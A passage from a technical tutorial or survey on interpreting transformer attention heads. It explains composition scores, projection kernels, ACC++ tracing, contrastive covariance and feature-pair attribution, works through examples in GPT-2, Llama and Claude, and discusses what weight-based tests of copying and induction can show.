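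They also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of the direction one component writes. Changing the multiple switched head 9.9's attention between the first name and the second, regardless of which name came first. The component therefore signals a position in the text rather than a particular name. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

To check whether the channels affect the model's answer as well as its attention, the team swapped their contents between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's margin in favour of the correct name and made it switch to the other name in 35% of cases. A single direction that earlier researchers had optimised for this achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions from the weights came fairly close without such training, but choosing them required knowing which heads to examine.

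The same channels matter in another task, where a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition components to values chosen to match the correct object's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and reached about 51% with eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The gain shows that the channels control which object the model selects, but the method isn't a practical way to improve the model because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the values.

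They list rotary position embeddings as a limitation, because a rotary head has no single W_QK. An analyst can still compute query and key scores from W_Q^T R(t) W_K, one token distance t at a time.

### Comparing subspaces instead of matrices

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, first released in January 2026, compares the 64-dimensional subspace that an earlier head writes to and the subspace that a later head's queries, keys or values read from. It discards the singular values.

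Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines:

PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64

PK is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. It is the squared Frobenius norm of B^T B', where the columns of B form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of B' form one for the other. PK also equals (64 × s)², where s is the composition score after setting all the nonzero singular values of both matrices to 1.

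In the example, head a writes along (1, 0, 1). As calculated earlier, this vector lies in the plane that head b's queries read, so PK is 1 for queries. Half of its squared length lies in the plane that the keys read, so PK is 0.5 for keys. Head coordinates and rotary positions don't change these planes, so each PK value applies at every distance between tokens.

The baseline is again the overlap between random subspaces, which is approximately normally distributed. For GPT-2 small, its mean is 64²/768 = 5.33 and its standard deviation is about 0.11. The model's values differed most from this baseline for pairings that can carry information (such as outputs with later queries), for matrices of the same type, and for queries with keys. Values were much closer to random when the later matrix was an output matrix, which reads nothing from the residual stream. The overlap therefore appears to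 reflect how the model uses its heads.

To compare the measures, the study used 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles, mostly from the Mary-and-John task. It ranked all 9,504 pairs of a head in an earlier layer and a head in a later one by each measure, then checked how near the top the known heads appeared. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. In GPT-2 small, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have known roles.

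| Model | Projection kernel: query, key, value | Composition score: query, key, value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.446, 0.451, 0.289 | 0.227, 0.352, 0.215 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.358, 0.283, 0.164 | 0.151, 0.157, 0.114 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.247, 0.369, 0.137 | 0.140, 0.275, 0.156 |

The projection kernel did better in every comparison except the one for values in GPT-2 small, where two general measures of matrix similarity scored higher, at 0.409 and 0.428. The test is also indirect, because a pair of heads counts in a measure's favour if the heads have known roles, even if nobody has shown that they communicate.

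The 20 head pairs with the highest values for query composition include links from inhibition head 8.10 to Name Mover Head 9.6 and to two of its backup heads. The top 20 for key composition include links from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no single component that stood out in key composition, so this result fits the idea that the connection uses many directions. Only one of the top 20 pairs for value composition joins two heads with known roles, and it is not the two-dimensional channel from head 3.0 to head 7.9. This measure, too, can miss a narrow channel, because one perfectly shared direction adds only 1 to a total that is already above 5 by chance.

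The study also found a hub, head 4.7 (L4H7 in its notation). Many earlier heads write in directions that this head's values read, and it writes in directions that many later heads read. Its attention pattern showed that each position mostly attends to itself, so the study calls it an Identity Head. It may pass information from earlier heads to later ones, but the residual stream already does this, and the study does not establish what the head adds.

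### Whether singular values should count

Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because this group includes many pairs that score high on only one measure. Still, an analyst who examines only the top pairs will get quite different lists depending on the measure.

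The composition score can be high because of a few strong directions, even if the heads share little else. The projection kernel (PK) ignores strength, so it can be high even if the heads share only weak directions. Suppose a later head reads two perpendicular directions with strengths 10 and 0.1, and an earlier head writes only along the weaker one. PK is 1, the highest possible value for a head that writes one direction, while the composition score is about 0.01. Unless the earlier head's output is unusually large, it will hardly affect the later head, so the composition score describes their connection better.

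Merullo and colleagues found that the components carrying the inhibition signal were not the strongest ones, which is a reason not to rely on strength either. The weighting should reflect how strongly real inputs use each direction. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the typical length of its output when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but residual vectors do not vary this way. If C is the average of x x^T over the vectors x that the earlier head reads, the typical length of the output of a product P is the square root of the trace of P C P^T. This weighting is better justified than either of the others, but it requires running the model on text.

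The study also objects that the composition score changes if an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between the two heads' weights. The projection kernel changes too, unless the matrix is a rotation or a scaled rotation. In a model with normalisation, rotations and overall rescaling are the main changes of this kind that preserve the model's function, so the objection gives little reason to prefer one measure over the other.

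### What a high score cannot show

A high score means that if the earlier head writes certain vectors, the later head's weights will respond to them. It doesn't show that the earlier head ever writes those vectors on real text. W_OV^a acts on whatever the earlier head attends to, but the score doesn't depend on that head's attention pattern. For example, a head might be able to write a strong signal about names but never attend to a name.

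Even a signal that reaches the later head may not affect where it attends. If the earlier head attends to the first token from every position, it writes the same vector everywhere. Through key composition, this adds the same amount to all of the later head's attention scores for a given query, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Other components may also cancel the signal by writing the opposite vector, or outweigh it with a much stronger one. The composition score also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a signal that attracts attention from one that repels it.

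In GPT-2 small, the strongest component of head 8.3 has a higher composition score with Name Mover Head 9.9 than any other component of an earlier head, yet removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suspect that it does a different job. Head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", for example, it attends to "book" far more than it would if the verb were "eating". Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the words head 8.3 attends to, but only from 9% to 12% on average and inconsistently across examples.

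The pair of heads found from the weights was worth testing, but only experiments on text could show when the connection matters. Tracing a single prompt provides some of that evidence, though Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) found in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that even a large contribution on actual text may have no causal effect on the task.

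## Explaining why a head attended to a token in a given text

Once a model has processed a text, an analyst can record every residual vector and split any attention score into exact parts, because the score is linear in each of its two inputs. Let o_c(i) be the vector that component c wrote at position i, where the components are the embedding and all the earlier heads and MLPs. With the normalisation factors fixed at their recorded values, x_i is the sum of these vectors, and

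s_ij = Σ_c Σ_c' o_c(i)^T W_QK o_c'(j)

In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 (counting from 0) has 118 components before it: the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLPs. One attention score therefore has 118², or 13,924, terms.

In the running example, suppose that the embeddings at positions 1 and 2 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that an earlier head writes (0, 0, 1) at both. When position 2 attends, its scores split as follows:

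| Part of the attending vector | Part of the attended vector | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding | 0 | 2 |
| Embedding | Earlier head | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier head | Embedding | 2 | 1 |
| Earlier head | Earlier head | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 |

The match between the two embeddings adds 2 more to position 2's score than to position 1's, and the earlier head's effect on the query adds 1 more to position 1's score than to position 2's. The earlier head's output on the key side adds 2 to both scores, so the softmax cancels it.

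Chen and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence on a later head by the standard deviation of its contributions across the attended positions. To check this measure, they subtracted one component's output at a time from the input of later attention layers and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, predictions tended to worsen more when the subtracted component had scored higher than others in its layer. The rank correlations, including those from a similar test for MLPs, ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

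A large contribution can be unrelated to the task under study. Chen and colleagues found that components in layer 0 received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts that lacked the Mary-and-John task. On these controls, components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier experiments had tied to the task appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer 0 components appeared almost as often as before. Running the same split on a matched control is an easy way to find components that act like a constant bias.

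A head or MLP can write many things at once, so even with a short list of components, we still don't know what information each one passed on. Researchers have therefore divided the vectors further by the singular directions of W_QK, by a feature that the researcher names, and by features that a separate network has learned.

### Tracing attention with ACC++

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for a few components and a low-dimensional subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. They called the method ACC, for attention-causal communication. Its 2026 successor, ACC++, works on one head and one pair of positions at a time:

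1. Split the attending vector into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each query-side singular direction u_k of W_QK. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A layer 9 head in GPT-2 small has 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates.
3. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score of every position the head could attend to.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
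5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The procedure then repeats on the attended side, using the key-side directions v_k. Here, removing a candidate component deletes what it wrote along v_k at every available position, because all these positions compete in the softmax.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a method that raises all the scores gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way. Let c_m be what a candidate adds to the scaled score of position m, and let p_m(t) be the attention weight on position m when the scores have reached a fraction t of their final size. The candidate's attribution for position j is

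∫ p_j(t) [c_j − Σ_m c_m p_m(t)] dt, with t running from 0 to 1

If a candidate adds the same amount to every position, the bracket is zero. The attributions of all the candidates add up to the actual attention weight minus the weight that even attention would give. For position 2 attending to itself, the running example has four candidates:

| Component | Direction | Added to position 1 | Added to position 2 | Attribution |
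|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | u_1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier head | u_1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Embedding | u_2 | 0 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Earlier head | u_2 | 0 | −1 | −0.17 |

The attributions sum to 0.17, the difference between the actual weight of 0.67 and an even 0.5. Removing the embedding's component along u_2 lowers the weight to 0.33.

Franco and colleagues set the threshold at k/n, where n is the number of positions the token can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 20 positions and k = 2.5, the threshold is 0.125, which is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly. A lower k gives larger circuits. Franco and colleagues describe the range as a heuristic, chosen because the distribution of attention weights bends there in the models they studied.

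To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly promote the model's answer, explains why each head among them attended where it did, and repeats the process for the components it finds. It needs one run of the model and no altered prompts. It does not explain why an MLP wrote a signal, so a trace through an MLP is incomplete.

The original ACC chose components and directions separately, so its signals had more dimensions. It also replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the attended token's score minus the average score of its competitors. This measure can give a component credit for lowering the score of a token that was already receiving almost no attention. The change of method made the circuits for the Mary-and-John task much smaller. A node is a component at particular token positions, and the table gives averages per prompt:

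| Model | Nodes: ACC, ACC++ | Connections: ACC, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688, 87 | 7,086, 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205, 85 | 639, 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123, 76 | 354, 147 |

The smaller circuits overlapped with circuits from earlier research about as well as the larger ones did, so the extra nodes in ACC seem to have been mostly noise. Evidence for the method comes from deleting the selected signals inside the running model, which changed task performance much more than deleting random signals did, even though the residual vectors before and after had a cosine similarity close to 0.99. The drop in attention weight below the threshold is not evidence for the method, because ACC++ keeps removing candidates until this happens.

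Removing the selected set breaks the attention, but the set might not produce the attention by itself. ACC++ ranks candidates only once and removes them greedily, so a smaller set might exist. The circuit also leaves out candidates that push attention away from the token, since removing them would raise the attention weight.

### How the judge tested ACC++ descriptions

The share of signals that were interpretable by the test described earlier ranged from 31% in Gemma-2 2B to 63% in GPT-2 small. One language model described each signal using the 40 contexts in which the signal was strongest, drawn from 10,000 texts. Another model then judged 20 of these contexts and 20 random ones, and accepted a context only if the description fitted both the attending and the attended token. Franco and colleagues compared the two acceptance rates with Fisher's exact test and limited false positives to 5%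 of the signals that passed.

This is a lenient standard. The median scores imply that a typical description in GPT-2 small fitted about 17 of the 20 strong contexts but also eight or nine of the random ones. In Gemma-2 2B it fitted about 16 strong contexts and 12 random ones. The strong contexts were among those used to write the description, so the test doesn't show that a description fits new examples. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. They report a median accuracy of 0.70 for descriptions of their signals in GPT-2 small and cite 0.76 for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

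The descriptions can still suggest hypotheses that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the Mary-and-John task fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the correct name comes second, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at the final "to", and Name Mover Head 9.9 attended from there to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, head 9.9 received different signals, described more generally as relating to parallel structure. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that a component of head 8.6 indicates a name's position rather than the name itself.

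Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the order of the names. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components but partly different signals for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The average difference between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with their syntactic distance, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

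### Contrastive covariance

ACC++ finds signals first and names them afterwards. Lee and colleagues start from a feature that the researcher has already named, such as the category of a word, and look for the directions in which queries and keys match on that feature:

1. For many queries, collect a key that matches on the feature and a key that doesn't. The two keys should be alike in every other respect.
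2. Average the matrix q k^T over the matching pairs and over the non-matching pairs. Subtract the second average from the first to get ΔC, the contrastive covariance.
3. Take the SVD of ΔC. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared total is an estimate of the feature's rank. The left singular vectors give directions for queries and the right ones give directions for keys.

(The averages are not strictly covariances, because the method does not subtract the means of the queries and keys.)

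Lee and colleagues first tried this on a task with known features. A single head receives 16 item vectors of length 32. Each item contains two hidden codes, z_1 and z_2, and one of ten labels. A selector vector contains the codes of one item, and the head has to find that item and output its label. The codes z_1 and z_2 consist of r_1 and r_2 random signs, respectively. The matrices A_1 and A_2 embed the codes in the items, and different matrices, B_1 and B_2, embed them in the selector.

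Consider ΔC for z_1. The contribution of z_2 is the same in both averages, so it cancels. If the keys ignore the labels, what remains is

ΔC = W_Q B_1 (E[z_1 z_1^T] − E[z_1 z_1'^T]) A_1^T W_K^T

where E denotes an average and z_1' is the code of the non-matching item. For random signs the difference in brackets is a multiple of the identity, so ΔC has rank r_1 as long as the head preserves all r_1 dimensions of the code.

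In trained heads with d_head = 8 or 16, the method recovered both ranks whenever r_1 + r_2 was smaller than d_head. When r_1 was 3, keys and queries clustered at the eight corners of a cube along the recovered directions, as expected for three signs. Swapping two items' key coordinates in the subspaces for both codes moved all of the attention from one item to the other. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

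### Several features in few dimensions

Rank recovery fails when the two codes together need more dimensions than the head has. The head then represents both codes in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Attention can still pick out the correct token if it scores highest, because the softmax gives the most weight to the highest score even when the other scores are not zero.

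Three categories can share a head with d_head = 2, for example. Place both the query and the key for each category at one of the points

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

A matching query and key score 1, and any other pair scores −0.5. If all the vectors are four times as long, the scores become 16 and −8, so nearly all the attention goes to the match. Each category gives a ΔC of rank 1, although the three categories have only two independent directions between them.

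Overlap also makes the features hard to change separately. Suppose an analyst tries to move a token from the second category to the first by changing its key's first coordinate from −0.5 to 1. The new key, (1, 0.87), scores 1 with the first category's query, but the change also lowers its score with the second category's query from 1 to 0.25.

In the toy task Lee and colleagues could see the overlap directly, because they knew how the codes entered the residual vectors. They computed

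G = B^T W_QK A

where A joins A_1 and A_2 side by side, and B joins B_1 and B_2. Each entry of G shows how strongly one coordinate of the selector's codes interacts with one coordinate of an item's codes. In a version of the task with continuous codes, G was nearly diagonal when the head had enough dimensions. The head had treated every coordinate as a separate feature, although the researchers had defined only two. With too few dimensions, coordinates from different codes interacted. In a real model A and B are unknown, and Lee and colleagues leave open how common such overlap is.

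### Categories and box labels in Llama

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, starting with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Using 2,000 prompts, they computed ΔC for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Each ΔC had rank 1, and keys and queries for the same category aligned. Exchanging key coordinates in the five-dimensional subspace moved attention to a word from another category much more effectively than exchanging them in a random subspace. The exchange did not move all of the attention, so these heads also respond to something else.

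The rank of 1 may partly reflect the design. All the prompts used for the fruit matrix request fruit, so their queries should be similar. If every query were the same vector q, the result would be

ΔC = q (mean matching key − mean non-matching key)^T

which has rank 1 however many dimensions the head uses to represent categories.

The other experiment used lists of nine objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in. A head can find the right label by the object's identity or its place in the list. ΔC for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and ΔC for identity had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either set of coordinates moved some attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. To test order, the researchers queried objects that they had not queried when computing ΔC. They ran the same kinds of intervention on Qwen 3-4B.

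They also divided individual scores between the two features by projecting the query onto the order subspace, then projecting the remainder onto the identity subspace. They called whatever was left unexplained. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts as order, because the order projection comes first. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, but some of the score remained unexplained. A larger subspace also tends to capture more of any query, so the comparison may favour identity.

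### Which of these outputs depend on head coordinates

ΔC is a matrix in head coordinates, unlike W_QK. If M multiplies the queries and M^−T multiplies the keys, each q k^T becomes M q k^T M^−1, and therefore

ΔC becomes M ΔC M^−1

The exact rank, the eigenvalues and the trace stay the same. The trace is useful because it equals the average score of matching pairs minus the average score of non-matching pairs.

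The singular values and singular vectors can change, and so can the rank estimate based on them. Suppose ΔC is [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Its leading singular value accounts for 87% of the squared total, so the 99% rule gives a rank of 2. Applying M = diag(10, 1) turns the matrix into [[1, 10], [0, 1]]. The leading singular value now accounts for 99.99%, so the rule gives a rank of 1, although the exact rank is still 2.

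Dividing a score between features has the same weakness, because it uses perpendicular projections and M does not preserve right angles. If the query is (2, 0) and the key is (1, 0), the score is 2. Projecting the query onto a feature whose query direction is (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which contributes 1, or half of the score. After the same M, the query is (20, 0), the key is (0.1, 0) and the feature's direction is (10, 1). The projection now contributes 1.98, or 99% of the score, which is still 2.

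Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 use rotary positions, so M can only rotate and rescale planes. Rotations preserve all of these results, but rescaling two planes by different amounts can change them, so the published ranks and shares may depend partly on how training scaled the planes. The effects of the interventions are still real, because changing the keys did move the attention. However, the same method could produce a different change to the keys in an equivalent version of the model.

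One remedy is to convert the head to the balanced coordinates described earlier before computing ΔC. Another replaces the perpendicular projection. If the columns of U span the column space of ΔC and those of V span its row space, and V^T U is invertible, the matrix

P = U (V^T U)^−1 V^T

splits each query into a part inside the feature's query subspace and a remainder that scores zero with every key in the feature's key subspace. A change of coordinates turns P into M P M^−1, so the resulting shares of the score stay the same. With noisy data, the analyst still has to decide which directions of ΔC to keep, and balanced coordinates at least make that choice reproducible.

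### Attribution to pairs of learned features

Contrastive covariance can only find features that researchers thought to test. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse autoencoders to supply the features. Their team at Anthropic had previously drawn attribution graphs, which show how features in one layer influence features in later layers. Those graphs held the attention patterns fixed, so they could show that a head had moved information from a token but not why it had attended to that token.

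A sparse autoencoder approximates a residual vector as a sum of feature directions w_f with strengths a_f, plus a constant b. Whatever it misses is an error e:

x_i = Σ_f a_f w_f + b + e_i

Making this substitution on both sides gives one term for each pair of features,

a_f a'_g (w_f^T W_QK w_g)

where a'_g is the strength of feature g at the attended position. Further terms involve the constants and the errors. The expansion is exact because it includes the errors. If 50 features are active at each position, it has 52², or 2,704, terms, which the analyst lists by size. The terms use W_QK and residual vectors only, so M has no effect on them.

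The analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. If feature g at position j influences feature f in the next layer at position i, one head's share of that influence is

a'_g a_f (w_f^T W_OV w_g) A_ij

Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. They trained an autoencoder for every layer so that each connection crosses only one layer. Otherwise, the number of routes through successive heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers. But influence passing through an MLP is then no longer linear, so its attribution may apply only to the prompt being studied.

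The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads that copied the name responded to any name and to features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, partly because other heads began to attend in their place. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

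Two separate matches led the model to "Sue" in the name "Mary Sue". Features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-and-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms between the two matches were weak, so the interaction had a rank of at least 2. An explanation that named only one pair of features would have missed the other match.

In another example, a multiple-choice question, key-side features for a correct answer interacted with query-side features for multiple-choice questions and with the query-side constant term. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose one. Suppressing the correct-answer features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice to that option.

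When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others did so if it didn't. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the stated one. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. The eigenvalues of W_QK tended to be positive in the heads that detect a fit and negative in those that detect a mismatch, a pattern that does not depend on the autoencoder's features.

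### What the feature terms leave out

The error terms keep the expansion exact, but they have no description. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model computed the correct-answer features, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens. The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Franco and colleagues cite this instability as a reason to work with the singular directions of the original model.

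A list of terms for one position explains its score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of every competing position. The terms for those positions, including negative terms, are available too, but the analyst has to find the important ones by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left positional information out of their analysis, so they could not say how the model would choose between two matching names at different distances.

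Overlapping features add another difficulty. In the head with three categories, a non-matching pair contributes −0.5 to the score. In a list of terms, this would look like inhibition between the two categories, even though it may only result from fitting three features into two dimensions.

Later research has tried to make the lists shorter. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the lists for GPT-2 small into rules that use one feature at each token. According to the paper, attention may depend on several interactions at once, and the features that matter most for what a head moves are not necessarily those that determine where it attends. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further to make their attention sparse. In one example, a few heads carried information about "large" to a later position,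 where it became information about "small". The paper lists the features on each side that drew this attention.

Many attribution graphs still omit how features influence attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes the attention patterns and notes that its calculated effects exclude this influence. A September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes the same limitation in graphs built from cross-layer transcoders, networks that replace a model's MLPs with sparse features.

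### Choosing a method

| | ACC++ | Contrastive covariance | Feature-pair attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen beforehand | A threshold and an answer to trace | A feature, with matching and non-matching examples | A trained dictionary of features for each layer |
| Left unexplained | Why MLPs wrote their signals; signals that opposed the attention | The part of the score outside the chosen features | Reconstruction errors; competition between positions |
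| Causal test | Delete the signals in the model and measure its answers | Exchange parts of two keys and measure attention | Strengthen or weaken features and measure attention and answers |

ACC++ is the easiest to apply to a new prompt, since it requires no training and no contrasting examples. Feature-pair attribution gives more readable units if someone has already trained a good dictionary for the model. Contrastive covariance is suited to testing a specific hypothesis. It also tests attention most directly, because it predicts which token the head will attend to after an intervention.

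These causal tests differ in how broadly their conclusions apply. Lee and colleagues compared their subspaces with random ones of the same size and averaged the results across a thousand test prompts, so their findings describe how a head behaves across a task. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku concern individual prompts, and Kamath and colleagues caution that a head may have other roles on other texts. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because later heads can compensate for the change.

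The methods can check one another. For example, if ACC++ yields a signal described as "second item in a pair", an analyst can write new prompts in which the attended token is or isn't the second item, compute ΔC, and exchange the part of the keys it identifies. If the description is right, the head's attention should follow the exchanged part, even in sentences without names.

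## What a head's matrices do and do not show about its function

Names such as "copying head" and "induction head" describe what a head does when a model processes text, but the head's matrices describe how it would respond to any input, including inputs it never receives. A name based on weights alone is therefore a prediction that an analyst still has to test on text.

### Copying and the eigenvalue test

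A head copies if attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that token next. To find copying in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues extended each head's W_OV to the vocabulary at both ends:

W_U W_OV W_E

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The entry in row a and column b is what the head adds to the logit of token a if it attends only to token b. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, before the final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, too many to read one by one.

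The eigenvalues give a shorter summary. An eigenvector of this matrix is a weighted combination of tokens, which might be plural words or one word with different capitalisations. If its eigenvalue is a positive real number, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. Random matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues suggests that the head copies. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw in the matrices' entries.

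The calculation is cheap, because the nonzero eigenvalues are also those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which has only d_head rows and columns.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah explains why the test suits small models. A copying head turns a feature for X into a feature that makes the model output X. In small models, token embeddings and unembeddings can stand in for these two sets of features, so a copying head's matrix should be roughly diagonal, with positive entries. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied more loosely, taking a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

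Heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have changed, so raw embeddings may be the wrong input for testing them. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* deals with this for a GPT-2 head by adding the first MLP's output to each embedding before computing the head's token-to-token attention scores.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. With a vocabulary of two tokens, one such matrix is

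[[−1, 2], [−4, 5]]

The matrix [[−1, 2], [−4, 5]] has trace 4 and determinant 3, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 3. But its first column, which gives the effect of attending to the first token, is (−1, −4), so attending to that token lowers its own logit by 1.

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, 2), with eigenvalue 3. They point in similar directions, and the first token is a difference between multiples of them:

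(1, 0) = 2 × (1, 1) − (1, 2)

The matrix leaves (1, 1) unchanged and triples (1, 2), so it maps 2 × (1, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, 0) to 2 × (1, 1) − 3 × (1, 2) = (−1, −4). If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that every token raised its own logit.

A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability, because the final softmax depends on the differences between logits. Here the second token's logit falls by 4, so the first token becomes more likely relative to the second, but less likely relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change. The transpose, [[−1, −4], [2, 5]], is a clearer failure. It has the same eigenvalues, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2.

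Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, warns that the eigenvalues of an attention pattern control only the long-run effect of applying it many times. This warning is also relevant to W_OV, which a head applies only once.

The eigenvalue test is still informative because the eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is the sum of every token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore show that the head copies on average. An analyst can also look at the matrix's diagonal, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than it raises any other token's. Elhage and colleagues found that these measures agreed in their model, but they did not consider any of them a fully robust definition of copying.

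None of these measures shows where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV and attend mainly to the current token. They suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. A head with a similar W_OV that attended to earlier tokens might instead make the model less likely to repeat them.

### Which parts of induction the weights contain

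In the text A B C A, an earlier head writes the information "preceded by A" at position 2. An induction head at position 4 should match its own token, A, with that information and copy the token at position 2, which is B.

The weights contain two parts of this algorithm. The first is the matching rule,

W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

where W_OV^prev belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the induction head. Each entry gives the effect on the attention score when the current token is a and the earlier head has moved token b to the attended position. Positive eigenvalues suggest that a token matches itself. The second part is copying, which the previous test covers.

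Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both parts. They had first noticed these heads because of their composition scores, but they concluded that this did not make the argument circular, since a large composition score gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

Neither matrix contains the earlier head's attention pattern. Changing that pattern while keeping both matrices the same changes what the induction head predicts after A B C A:

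| The earlier head attends to | Where the later head finds a match for A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The previous token | Position 2 | B |
| The token itself | Positions 1 and 4 | A |
| The token two back | Position 3 | C |

Only the first row describes induction. An analyst can partly predict the earlier head's attention pattern from its weights. If the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, multiplying W_QK by these vectors on both sides shows which pairs of positions the head favours. In a rotary model, the matrices W_Q^T R(t) W_K give similar information. But the pattern also depends on the tokens and the softmax, so the analyst must run the model to confirm the prediction.

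Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow one another doesn't help with such a sequence, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. This is strong evidence that they carry out the induction algorithm, though it doesn't show what else they do.

### Heads that pass the same test but behave differently

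In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that perform induction with inexact matches. In a rhyming text, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched the vowel sounds, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. The usual induction score counts only exact repetitions of tokens, so it misses this behaviour. A token-to-token matrix could miss it too, because the sound features may appear only after earlier layers have processed the words.

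Two heads that perform exact induction can also have different roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some seemingly redundant induction heads specialise in long repeated passages and others in short ones.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compares two induction heads in a small attention-only model, using a measure of complexity based on how much the loss rises when a head's weights change slightly. The two heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Removing that head most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

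### Position: what ρ measures

Induction heads have to recognise a repeated token whether it occurred ten tokens ago or a thousand. In a rotary model, this suggests that their scores should depend little on distance. Bento tests this idea with a number called ρ (rho), which an analyst can compute without running the model:
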